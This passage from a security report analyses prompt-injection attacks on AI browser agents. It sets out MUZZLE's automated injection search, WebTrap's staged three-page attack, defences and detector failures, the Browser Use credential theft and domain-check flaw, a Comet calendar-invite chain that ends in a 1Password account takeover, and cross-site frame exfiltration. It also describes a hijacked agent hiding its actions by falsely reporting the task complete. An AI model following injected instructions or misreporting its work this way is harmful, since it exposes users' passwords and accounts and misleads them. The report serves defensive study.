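| WASP's general template | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| WASP's template that names the user's task | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 91.7% | 58.3% |
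| WebTrap | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| MUZZLE, all sites | Browser Use with GPT-4o | 43 of 55 runs | 18 of 55 runs |
| MUZZLE, forum only | Browser Use with GPT-4.1 | 10 of 15 runs | 10 of 15 runs |
| MUZZLE, code-hosting site only | Agent-E with GPT-4o | 9 of 15 runs | 7 of 15 runs |

The two studies define a start differently. WebTrap counts any step that a judging model classified as pursuing the attacker's goal, while MUZZLE counts runs in which the agent adopted that goal. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is often large, and quoting only one of them could make the same agent look either hopelessly insecure or fairly safe.

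### MUZZLE, an automated attacker

MUZZLE is a program that searches for working injections without human help. It attacks agents in a closed environment with a code-hosting site, a forum, a classifieds site and a database manager. The search has five steps:

1. MUZZLE runs the agent on a harmless task, such as replying to an open issue, and records what the agent reads and does.
2. It ranks the places on those pages where an attacker could write, according to how visible they are to the agent and how much text they hold.
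3. It puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again, to see where the text lands in the model's context.
4. It writes an injection, tries it on the model with that context, and rewrites it until the model's next step departs from the user's task.
5. It plants the text, runs the complete agent and judges the result. After a failure, it changes the wording or moves to another place.

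This attacker is highly adaptive. During the search, it also needs to watch the traffic between its own copy of the agent and the model. Planting the finished text on a real site would take only an ordinary user account.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on eleven combinations of site and goal, running each five times against Browser Use with GPT-4o. The first version of the attack made the agent adopt the attacker's goal in 40 of the 55 runs but succeeded completely in only 9. Up to five rounds of revision raised the number of complete successes to 18, but the number of runs in which the agent adopted the goal rose only to 43. Testing only the first version would have given a complete success rate of 16% instead of 33%.

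The attacker's goal also affected the success rate. The agent gave up the user's login details in four of five runs, after MUZZLE presented a fake login page as a verification step for the task. It tried in four runs to add a hidden data feed to a code repository but never finished, probably because that required filling in a long form. Two of the eleven combinations required the agent to move to a second site and do damage there, which it did in three of ten runs.

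GPT-4o often abandoned an attack midway, especially before deleting something. On the forum, it adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs and completed it in 7. GPT-4.1 completed all 10 attacks it adopted, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B completed all 9. The harness also made a difference. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser, and the planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded. If an injection hijacks the browser component, the planner gets no information about what that component is doing and has no basis for intervening.

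The paper reports 44 discovered attacks, which matches the number of successful runs in its tables, so the count includes repeated successes with the same goal on the same site. In a direct comparison with ten runs per site, MUZZLE's injections succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's template in 20%. The team chose goals for which it already had a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a finished attack works and is weak evidence of the chance of finding one.

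None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection, and the models are well behind those in current products. Adapting an attack probably still takes little time. One successful search took about fifteen minutes, including setting up the websites.

### WebTrap and long tasks

The attacker in *WebTrap* spreads the instructions over three pages and, unlike the attacker in MUZZLE, can't adapt to the agent. On the first page, the attacker places text that looks like a navigation hint and leads the agent onto a detour. On the second, the attacker claims that another job must come before the user's task. On the third, the attacker requests the harmful action and then sends the agent back to finish the user's task.

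Each text requires only a short step from the agent. In a pilot test, agents followed a one-step detour more often than a longer one, and more than half of them came back afterwards. On the long GitLab tasks, staging the attack raised the success rate from 25.0% with the final text alone to 66.7% with all three texts. The full attack reached 77.8% on the long Reddit tasks. These samples are small, since the percentages are consistent with 24 GitLab tasks and 18 Reddit tasks.

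Across repeated runs of the long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task 47.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the best of the older attacks. When both succeeded, an owner who checked only that the agent had paid the printer would have noticed nothing wrong.

Longer tasks were also riskier. WebTrap's success rate rose from 54.8% on tasks with six navigation steps to 71.4% on tasks with ten. In a separate test with made-up browsing histories, longer histories made the model more likely to continue in the same direction, even when the direction was wrong. They also made it more likely to doubt a correct path, which may help an attacker who offers a correction.

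The researchers simplified the websites and gave the harmful actions an easy interface, so that an agent could not pass the test just by being clumsy. This is a sensible way to study an agent's judgement, but attacks on real websites would probably fail more often. Seven other models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 29.2% or more of the tests. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

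### What developers report

Some developers publish injection test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic has also published results for its Chrome extension in a post on prompt injection defences. The attacker tried and combined many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the extension's improved safeguards. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Anthropic warns that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

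Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists browser use among the areas with the largest gains in resistance to injection over Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports a browser attack success rate of 0% across 129 test scenarios. This figure is directly comparable with the 1.4% for Opus 4.5 only if the attackers had the same number of tries and the same freedom to adapt in both tests. It also covers only one model, and Anthropic has since released others, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

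An injection test by the security company Gray Swan covers more than browsers. In that test, attackers got through to Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from the month before, and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A model's injection rate means little without the number of attempts and the setting, because both can change it greatly. VentureBeat reports results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 in a system with a graphical interface, which is similar to browsing but not limited to it. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

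These figures all come from tests of Anthropic's models, so they don't show how agents from OpenAI or Google compare. Tests of a model's resistance also leave out attacks that bypass the model, like the faked clicks on Claude's extension. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### How entry defences work

Entry defences try to keep hostile text from steering the model, whichever route the text took. The simplest is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting, together with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The harness may also repeat the user's request after the page, so that the model reads a legitimate instruction last. The model still reads the hostile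 text, however, and may follow it.

Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite the page before the agent sees it. This can break attacks that depend on an exact string, unusual formatting or a particular order. It does much less against attacks that work through their meaning. If a comment says that the printer has changed its bank account, an accurate paraphrase will keep that claim. Rewriting could also damage details that the agent needs, such as an invoice number.

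A detector is a separate model that looks for injections and removes the suspicious text or stops the agent. Mudryi and colleagues cite a result from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, in which a detector cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4 agent from about 25% to about 8%. That was a useful improvement at the time, but attacks still succeeded roughly a third as often as before.

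Developers can also train the agent's model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page has no authority. Training examples include hostile instructions in the low-ranking text and teach the model to ignore them. Special tokens can mark where each source begins. Unlike a detector, this adds no extra step while the agent works. However, Mudryi and colleagues note that such training often fails to carry over to attacks designed to get around it.

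*WebTrap* compared several defences that don't require retraining the agent's model. The table shows the results for the long GitLab tasks:

| Defence | Agent took a step towards the attacker's goal | Agent completed it | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 91.7% | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Warning in every message | 91.7% | 12.5% | 58.3% |
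| Reminder on every page to trust only the user's task | 100.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Filter, used only on pages that fail a first check | 58.3% | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| Filter, used on every page | 37.5% | 4.2% | 58.3% |

The warnings and reminders kept many attacks from being completed but hardly any from starting. The filters did best at preventing both. With each of the five defences, the agent finished fewer of the user's tasks than with no defence, although the difference between 58.3% and 75.0% is only four tasks out of 24. The loss of usefulness was clearer in a second experiment, in which the agent worked through folders of files. The filters stopped every attack, but they also removed the information the agent needed to navigate the folders, and it completed none of its users' tasks.

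### What adaptive attacks do to defences

In those tests, the attacker knew nothing about the defences. A real attacker who had practised on the same product might know a lot about them, so the low rates in the table are probably optimistic.

The AgentDojo result has a similar problem, since a detector that recognises familiar attacks may miss new ones. Syros and colleagues ran nine detectors on 817 records of pages containing MUZZLE's injections and 109 records of clean pages. The detectors' developers had reported nearly perfect results in their own tests, but here most of the detectors caught very little:

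- DataSentinel caught 32.2% of the injected pages and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean ones.
- Prompt Guard caught 22.5% and wrongly flagged 1.8%.
- Llama Guard 4 caught 14.3% and had no false alarms.
- One version of ProtectAI's detector caught 89.5%, but it also flagged 98.2% of the clean pages, which makes it useless.

False alarms are a serious problem because most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, DataSentinel would raise about 170 false alarms for every attack it caught, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

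The surrounding page also affected detection. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose to 59.5% when it received the injections alone, so the rest of the page seems to have hidden many of them. DataSentinel's rate fell to 1.3% on the isolated injections, which suggests that it had been reacting to something else on the page.

MUZZLE tuned its injections to fool the agents but not to evade these detectors. An attacker could add a detector to the search and keep rewriting the text until it fooled the agent and passed the detector. Zverev and colleagues base their warning about adaptive attackers on work by Nasr and colleagues (2026). Filters and special training are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for the others.

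A deceptive form may persuade an agent without containing an injected command for a detector to find. Wu and colleagues therefore built a module called Supervisor that checks environment and intention consistency before a risky action. It reduced the success of their attacks by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. They had designed those attacks around the same two kinds of consistency, so Supervisor may do less well against other kinds of deception.

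### Why a low rate can still matter

An agent that resists 99% of attacks may still be compromised if it faces many of them. If each hostile page independently succeeds with probability p, then all n hostile pages the agent reads fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows other values:

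| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 57% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the attack success rate to a tenth lets the agent read about ten times as many hostile pages at the same overall risk. But an attacker who can easily produce ten times as many pages or emails cancels the gain.

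Only hostile pages count towards n, and they are rare in ordinary browsing. The search of Common Crawl described earlier found injections on about eight pages per million, many of them harmless. At that rate, an agent would have to read about 12.5 million random pages to encounter 100 injections. A single user's agent will never read that many, but the agents of a vendor with a million users could together do so in a day or two. The average rate also doesn't apply to someone an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can send that person a hundred emails for almost nothing.

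By the same calculation, an attacker with a true success rate of 1% would still have about a 27% chance of failing in every one of 129 independent scenarios. Opus 5's result of zero is therefore good evidence against a rate of 8%, but it doesn't rule out 1%.

The formula assumes that each page's outcome is independent of the others, which often isn't true. The clearest exception is repeating the same attack against the same agent, where the formula overstates the risk because some settings are much harder to break than others. If the attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the overall rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts and reached almost 100% long before the 200th. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attacks presumably had little or no chance in some settings, however often the attacker tried.

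An attacker who learns from failures raises the risk, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The risk also rises when one page prepares the agent for the next, as in *WebTrap*, because a later page's chance of success depends on what the agent has already accepted.

Attack outcomes are also correlated across users of the same product, because the users share a model and a harness. A text that works on one agent will probably work on many. An attack that fails against one agent will also tend to fail against the rest, so the chance that at least one user falls victim on a given day is lower than the formula suggests. But when an attack does work, the product may have thousands of victims before anyone notices.

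## What do two complete attacks look like, layer by layer?

Researchers have published two attacks in enough detail to trace how a hostile sentence leads to a stolen password, which success rates don't show. One comes from Mudryi and colleagues' 2025 inspection of the code of Browser Use, an open-source agent. The other, which the security company Zenity (2026) announced in March, targeted Perplexity's browser Comet. In both cases the researchers stole credentials they had set up themselves.

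### How a web page entered Browser Use's prompt

Mudryi and colleagues examined version 0.1.44. Before each call to the model, the harness filled in a template with the system prompt, the user's task, the names of any stored secrets and the elements of the current page. Plain markers showed where the page started and ended, but the template included no warning that the text between them was untrusted. Developers also had no built-in way to connect an outside checker, such as a second model that reviews each action.

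The paper partly blames the placement of the page text at the end of the prompt. Its sample template shows that order, but a list in the same section puts the user's task last. The paper doesn't report comparing the two orders, so it's hard to know how much the position mattered. The missing warning seems a stronger criticism, although the WebTrap results suggest that adding one would have reduced the attacks but not ended them.

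In the team's demonstration with GPT-4o, an issue in a public code repository exploited the template's format to make the agent give up its test credentials. The issue's text imitated the layout of the harness's own messages, so after the harness inserted the page, the prompt seemed to contain another system message and a new task. The model switched to the new task. The text also repeated the required answer format, presumably so that the harness could still parse the model's replies.

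### Placeholders for passwords

An agent that logs in to websites needs passwords, but its owner may not want to send them to the company that hosts the model. Browser Use dealt with this by giving the model placeholders:

1. The owner gives the harness a table that pairs each secret's name with its real value.
2. The harness puts only the names in the prompt.
3. The model answers with an action that contains a name, such as typing "x_password" into a login field.
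4. The harness swaps in the real value just before it performs the action.

Using placeholders keeps the password from the model's host, as long as the password doesn't appear in a screenshot. It does little against a hijacked agent, because in version 0.1.44 the harness swapped in the real value without checking which site would receive it. The text in the issue told the agent to visit the researchers' site and submit every placeholder it had. The harness then supplied the real test username and password.

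Mudryi and colleagues call the mechanism a workaround and score the credential theft at 8.8 out of 10. They add that a model can pick the wrong placeholder by mistake, which would make the harness send the wrong secret even with no attacker involved.

The task in the demonstration didn't require a login, since the repository was public. If the owner had supplied credentials only for tasks that needed them, there would have been none for the same injection to steal. This precaution wouldn't help with the invoice task, where the agent needs to log in to the bank.

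### The flaw in the address check

Browser Use let its owner list the domains the agent was allowed to visit. Before opening an address, the harness extracted the domain and compared it with the list. The vulnerability publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-47241 was a mistake in how the harness extracted the domain.

A web address can include a port number after the host name, as in `example.com:8080`. To remove the port, the code cut the address at the first colon and kept what came before. This works for ordinary addresses, but an address can also include a username and password before the host, as in `username:password@host:port`. The first colon then comes right after the username, so the code compared the username with the list and ignored the host.

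An attacker could therefore write an allowed domain in the username field and put any other destination after the @ sign. The address passed the check, and the browser, which reads such addresses correctly, connected to the other destination. In the team's test, the harness treated the destination as example.com while the browser opened a service on the local machine. Python's standard URL library can return the host name by itself, so the mistake was easy to avoid.

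The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45, released on May 3, 2025 (Zunic, 2026, *browser-use 1.0.8*), about two weeks before the paper came out.

The flaw removed a barrier that should have held after an attacker took control of the agent. It didn't provide that control by itself, because it put no text in the model's context. The attacker still needed an injection, or at least a link that the agent would follow. Suppose the firm's owner had limited the invoice agent to the printer's site and the bank, and an attacker left a comment on the billing page instructing the agent to send the bank password to the attacker's server. A working check would refuse to open that server, so the harness would never swap in the password there. With the flaw, a disguised address for the server would pass the check.

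The demonstrated credential theft didn't use the flaw. The demonstration's code set no list of allowed domains, so the harness permitted every address. The paper explains how an attacker could combine the two weaknesses but demonstrates them separately. The flaw made no difference to an owner who had never set a list, because there was no restriction to bypass.

The public advisory for the flaw, OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), reproduces code with another weakness, a setting named `disable_security` that is on by default. A later settings page from Browser Use describes the setting as disabling all of the browser's security features, advises against using it, and lists it as off by default. If the setting had the same effect in 2025, owners who kept the default were running the agent without many of the protections people expect from a browser.

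### Why the same flaw scores 9.3 and 4.0

The paper and the advisory in GitHub's database both give the address flaw a score of 9.3 (critical), while MITRE's record gives it 4.0 (medium). According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), the lower score dates from May 3, 2025, two days before GitHub's database published the advisory, so it is not a later correction.

Both scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings of how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much harm follows. The assessors agree that an attacker can exploit this one over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and that the effects reach beyond the faulty component. They disagree about everything else:

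| | GitHub advisory | MITRE record |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity | None | Low |
| Loss of availability | Low | None |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 1.44 |
| Score | 9.3 | 4.0 |

For a flaw whose effects reach other components, the score is 1.08 × (exploitability + impact), rounded up to one decimal place. GitHub's and MITRE's scores differ mostly because they rate the impact differently. Changing only the impact ratings to MITRE's would lower GitHub's 9.3 to 5.8, whereas changing only the difficulty from low to high would lower it to 7.5.

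The advisory mentions access to services on the local machine and internal network, which would explain its high rating for lost confidentiality. MITRE's record, as reproduced by Intruder, has only a one-sentence description of the coding error. Its ratings fit a narrower view, in which the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't and any theft after that is a separate problem. The high difficulty rating may reflect the attacker's need to steer the agent first.

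The lower score seems more accurate for the flaw alone, and the higher one for an agent that reads strangers' text while holding passwords or running inside a company network. Databases still differ on the rating. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*, a record from June 2026, repeats the ratings behind the 9.3, while *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the 4.0. A company that patches in order of score could treat the flaw as an emergency or leave it for months, depending on which database it uses.

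### What Browser Use has changed since

The domain limits failed again after the fix. In June 2025, version 0.3.0 closed another bypass, which Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Improper Access Control* (2025) rates as critical. Version 0.12.7, from May 2026, closed two more gaps. Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Path Traversal* explains that IP addresses written in unusual formats got past the option to block them, and that one tool could silently switch off the owner's list of allowed domains. The harness has to enforce a domain limit on links, redirects, pop-ups, scripts and every tool that can open a page.

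Password handling improved more. By July 2026, owners could restrict a secret to particular domains, according to Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, though the guide's first option still made secrets available on all sites. The guide also advised turning off screenshots, because they could show the model a password that the harness had just typed.

Version 1.0, released on November 10, 2026, is a rewrite in which the model writes Python code to control Chrome instead of picking from a short list of actions. To enter a password, the model calls a function with the secret's name. If the owner has tied that secret to a domain, the harness checks the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes, and it types nothing if it can't establish that address. This should stop the model from typing a password into a site like the one in the 2025 demonstration. But owners can still supply a secret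 without a domain, and then this check doesn't apply. The company's hosted service is stricter. Browser Use says the service's current interface requires a list of permitted host names for each credential.

The rewrite also created a new way to steal secrets. In 2025 the model could only refer to a secret by name, and the harness filled in the value. Now the real values are in the same process that runs the model's code, and Browser Use warns that this code can read them. A hijacked model could bypass the typing function, read the password directly and send it out with its own Python code. The domain limits don't cover most of that code's network requests.

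Zunic candidly describes those limits as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". This concedes the main point, because prompt injection can make a normally well-behaved model work for someone else. The documentation recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted tasks. That would help protect the rest of the computer, but not the passwords the owner put inside it with the agent.

The model now also reviews each run afterwards and reports whether it noticed an injection. This should help with investigations, but the report arrives after the password has been stolen. Human approval could stop the theft earlier. AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* found no decisions where the agent required human approval, while Zunic lists approval for sensitive steps among the controls that enterprise customers can ask about.

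### Comet: from a calendar invitation to a password vault

1Password is a password manager that stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Perplexity and offered an extension for Comet. 1Password promised that credentials would stay private even when people used the browser's AI features.

Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires the account password and a Secret Key, a code created on the user's device that the company can't recover. A phished password alone is therefore not enough. Once the user has signed in, the browser extension makes access much easier. In the setup examined in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

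The attack went through these steps:

1. **Invitation.** The attacker sent a calendar invitation with normal meeting details at the top. The instructions were much further down, where a person was unlikely to scroll but the agent would still read them.
2. **Redirected task.** The user asked Comet to handle the meeting. The hidden text told the agent that the normal way to accept didn't work and gave it the attacker's link to use instead.
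3. **Unlocked vault.** The instructions led Comet to 1Password's website, where the unlocked extension signed it in.
4. **Stolen login.** Comet searched for an entry, opened it, revealed the password and read it into its context.
5. **Exfiltration.** Comet opened an address on the attacker's server with the username and password written into the address itself. The hidden text presented this as confirming the meeting.
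6. **Cover.** Comet returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished the task.

The promise of privacy failed at step 4. The agent could open the vault's website and press the button that reveals passwords to people, so it didn't have to get the password out of the extension.

As in the attack on Browser Use, the attacker's text imitated the agent's internal format. Zenity's researchers had extracted Comet's system prompt and copied how it represented buttons and reminders. They also mixed Hebrew with English and told part of the instructions as a story, because they thought this would make a safety filter less likely to recognise an attack. This took a lot of preparation, but an attacker would have to do it only once for all Comet users.

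Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious. The user still had to delegate the invitation to Comet while the 1Password extension was installed and unlocked, which is normal for someone who uses both products as intended. Zenity's account shows that the chain can work but, like the Browser Use paper, gives no success rate.

### From one login to the whole account

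In a longer version of the attack, Comet opened the account settings and started a password change. 1Password required the current password, which the 1Password extension filled in. Comet set a new password chosen by the attacker. After a password change, 1Password offers the user a downloadable Emergency Kit containing the account's email address and Secret Key. Comet read both and sent them to the attacker, who then had everything needed to sign in on a new device.

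The takeover made the theft much worse because the attacker could now read the whole vault directly, without needing Comet to look up other entries one at a time. Zenity Labs points out that a vault may also contain notes, keys for online services and recovery codes for other accounts.

Two-factor login on the 1Password account would have stopped the attacker from signing in, even with the new password and the Secret Key. Comet could still have read entries in the user's open session, as it did in the first version of the attack. The attack might also still have changed the owner's account password. Two-factor login on the website that the stolen login belonged to could still help, unless the user kept the second factor in the same vault.

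Single sign-on, in which an employer's identity system controls the login, would have blocked the takeover earlier. With it, users can't reset their own 1Password password without an administrator's approval, so Comet couldn't have either. Single sign-on also leaves individual entries exposed.

### Why the attack needed no software bug

Each component did what its designers intended. The calendar displayed an invitation, Comet read it and followed links, and the extension, which the user had unlocked, signed the browser in. 1Password's website showed an entry to someone with a valid session. The last step was a page request that the browser did not distinguish from any other.

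Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, make the same point in 1Password's defence, saying that the attack bypassed none of the product's security controls and did not break its encryption. For example, the extension fills a password only on sites that match the saved address, and it has no function for exporting the whole vault. Both limits are real, but neither helped here. Comet was on the real 1Password site, so the address matched, and the attacker could get the whole vault through the account takeover.

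1Password concluded in November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability, while Perplexity acknowledged one in December. Perplexity's view seems more reasonable for Comet, because a browser that can't distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's has a design weakness even if its code has no bugs. But 1Password's defaults also mattered. Its designers assumed that whoever was using an unlocked browser was the user, which was no longer safe to assume once the company offered its extension for a browser with an agent.

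This also affected how long the response took. Zenity reported the attack on November 3, 2025. 1Password published its advisory and new setting 88 days later, and Perplexity introduced its measures after 102 days. The companies had to decide how much convenience to give up, whereas a coding error like the one in Browser Use has a definite patch, after which the check either works or doesn't.

### Which fixes are optional

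Perplexity improved its detection of injections like this one and made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions. These changes apparently apply to everyone. They lower the risk but don't remove it.

Perplexity also added a way to block the agent from chosen websites, though users have to add each site themselves. Zenity Labs considers this the strongest of the three measures, because it works no matter what an attacker gets the model to do, and says that blocking 1Password would have prevented the entire attack. The same option would protect the firm's password vault during the invoice task, but not its bank account, because the agent needs the bank's website to pay the bill.

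1Password's new option turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Users can also make the extension require approval before it fills in a login, through a prompt the agent can't see. According to Zenity, the two settings together would have made the attack impossible. Both are needed, because without the prompt the agent might still have used autofill to sign in. Neither would obviously help a user who had already signed in to the vault's website and left it open. Hall and Sen also recommend locking the extension before browsing untrusted content, but someone whose agent reads email all day would rarely be able to unlock it.

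None of 1Password's protections against this attack were on by default when Zenity published its account. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* contrasts them with Perplexity's response to a related attack, which was to block Comet's access to local files in code for all users. Making the stronger settings the default would protect people who never read security advisories, but everyone would see more sign-in prompts.

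1Password has since taken a different approach with another agent. According to 1Password, the agent in 1Password for Claude asks for access, the user approves the request in a separate desktop app, and 1Password fills in the login without showing it to the model. The user therefore has to approve each new login that an injection tries to trigger. Once the agent is inside the account, though, protection depends on what the website and the harness let it do there.

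### The two attacks step by step

In the table below, initial access includes both reading the hostile text and following it. The layer numbers come from MAESTRO: the model (1), its data (2), the agent framework (3), the browser and its hosting (4), and security controls (6). Neither attack relied on the logs in layer 5 or on other agents in layer 7, and the browser in layer 4 only performed its normal functions. The Comet attack adds evidence for one link in the cascade that Mudryi and colleagues proposed, because injected text led the agent to change an account's security settings.

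| Step | Phase | Layers | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser Use** | | | |
| The harness passes a hostile issue to the model | Initial access | 2, 3 | A filter on page text, though new wording may pass |
| The model replaces the user's task with the attacker's | Initial access | 1, 3 | A planner that never sees raw page text |
| The agent opens the attacker's site | Post-exploitation | 3, 4, 6 | A list of allowed domains, which the demonstration didn't set and the address flaw could have defeated |
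| The harness swaps in the real credentials and submits them | Post-exploitation | 3, 6 | Secrets tied to their own domains, or no secrets for a task without a login |
| **Comet** | | | |
| Comet reads the invitation | Initial access | 2, 3 | A filter on calendar text, though new wording may pass |
| Comet adds the hidden steps to the user's request | Initial access | 1, 3 | A plan fixed before the agent reads the invitation |
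| Comet opens 1Password and the extension signs it in | Post-exploitation | 3, 4, 6 | Blocking the agent on 1Password's site, or turning off automatic sign-in and requiring approval for autofill |
| Comet reveals and reads a login | Post-exploitation | 2, 3, 6 | Blocking the agent on 1Password's site |
| Comet sends the login inside a web address | Post-exploitation | 3, 4 | A rule against opening new sites after reading secrets |
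| Comet changes the account password and reads the Secret Key | Post-exploitation | 2, 3, 6 | Single sign-on, or blocking the agent on 1Password's site |
| Comet sends the account details to the attacker | Post-exploitation | 3, 4 | A rule against opening new sites after reading secrets |
| The attacker signs in on a new device | Post-exploitation | 6 | Two-factor login |

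## How can a hijacked agent carry data between websites?

In the Comet attack, the agent moved a password from 1Password's website to the attacker's server even though the browser enforced the same-origin policy throughout. The policy limits what a page's scripts can read from other sites, but in this case the agent did all the reading and sending.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent

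Suppose the firm's owner has the agent check the bank balance before replying to a question on the printing company's billing page. A hostile comment there makes the agent include the balance in its public reply:

1. The harness reads the bank's page. It can do this because it is part of the browser, or an extension with the user's permission, and not part of a website.
2. The balance stays in the model's context when the agent moves to the billing page.
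3. The model chooses to type the balance into the reply box, and the harness enters it as if the owner were typing.
4. The billing page sends the reply to its own server, as it would with anything a user typed there.

No script from one origin requests data from another, so the browser has nothing to block. Wang and colleagues call this a violation of the same-origin policy. It might be more accurate to say that the browser still applies the policy, but the policy no longer keeps the two sites' data apart.

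Modern browsers reinforce the same-origin policy with site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues point out that agents cross these boundaries by design. For example, an agent that emails a summary of a news article needs access to both the article and the mailbox.

Lee and colleagues also demonstrated an attack that doesn't require fooling the model. The attacker uses a memory bug to take over the process displaying a malicious page, then sends the agent forged messages that look like the user's own requests. The two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions they tested were all vulnerable. This attack is much harder than posting a comment because it requires a working browser exploit.

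### The embedded-frame attack

A web page can display a page from another site inside a frame. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, the user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a sensitive page, and asks the agent for a summary. Injected text makes the agent include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which is then submitted automatically to the attacker.

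Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed this attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, using harmless test pages. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing from the page around it. The University of Washington, where both work, compares this to an ad on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

The first version works only if the sensitive site lets other websites display it in a frame and its cookie settings let the browser send the user's cookies when the page loads in the frame. Without the cookies, the frame would normally show a logged-out page. Websites with private data usually restrict framing, cookies or both, so this version would fail against many of them.

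The reverse version is more worrying because the attacker only has to get a frame onto the sensitive page, for example by buying an ad. It needs neither setting, because the user has opened that page normally.

To find out which other products might be vulnerable, the researchers made pages about a fictional Alice, each naming a different animal she liked. Horses appeared only in a frame, so an agent that included them in its answer had read the frame. The table shows the results from January and February 2026.

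| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when asked | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, normal mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode | No |
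| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that the agent did it at least once, while a "no" may only mean that it refused.

The agents in the first four rows meet the conditions for the frame attack because they can both read the frame and type into a form. The researchers also asked each agent to follow the instructions on a test page. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Gemini and Comet refused. The refusals came from the models, so a better injection might have succeeded.

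Firefox had the most restrictive design. Its assistant received page text only when the user clicked a button, and the user could see the exact prompt, which left out frames. Copilot in Edge ignored frames but freely read every open tab. It couldn't type into pages, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it read.

Only Claude showed the ability to run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside frames from other sites. An attacker who controlled Claude could therefore run code on a site without finding a flaw in the site. Anthropic limits this by blocking Claude from some sensitive categories of site, such as banking.

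### Have the products changed?

Some of these results are out of date. Gemini couldn't type into pages when the study began, but it gained that ability in late January with auto browse, which moved it into the riskier group. Copilot couldn't act on pages in the study, but that result doesn't cover Copilot Cowork, which Edge now offers.

The full attack worked only on Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. The study covered neither product, so it can't show whether they have the same weakness.

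Anthropic added permission prompts for sensitive actions to Claude's extension on May 6, after LayerX showed that another extension could hijack it. AI Central's *Open Sesame* reports that LayerX got around the prompts within three hours by forcing Claude into the mode where it acts without asking. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had used the same mode in their tests.

Other researchers have demonstrated working injections, which the university's study lacked. LayerX's BioShocking game, described earlier, worked on both Claude and Comet. According to The Hacker News (2026), LayerX reported the attack to vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so it existed before or during the university's tests. Mascellino adds that the game could have redirected the agent to any site where the user was logged in. In August, Zenity also demonstrated attacks on Gemini in Chrome. These attacks did not use embedded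 frames, but they make it hard to dismiss the university's findings as purely theoretical.

### SOPBench

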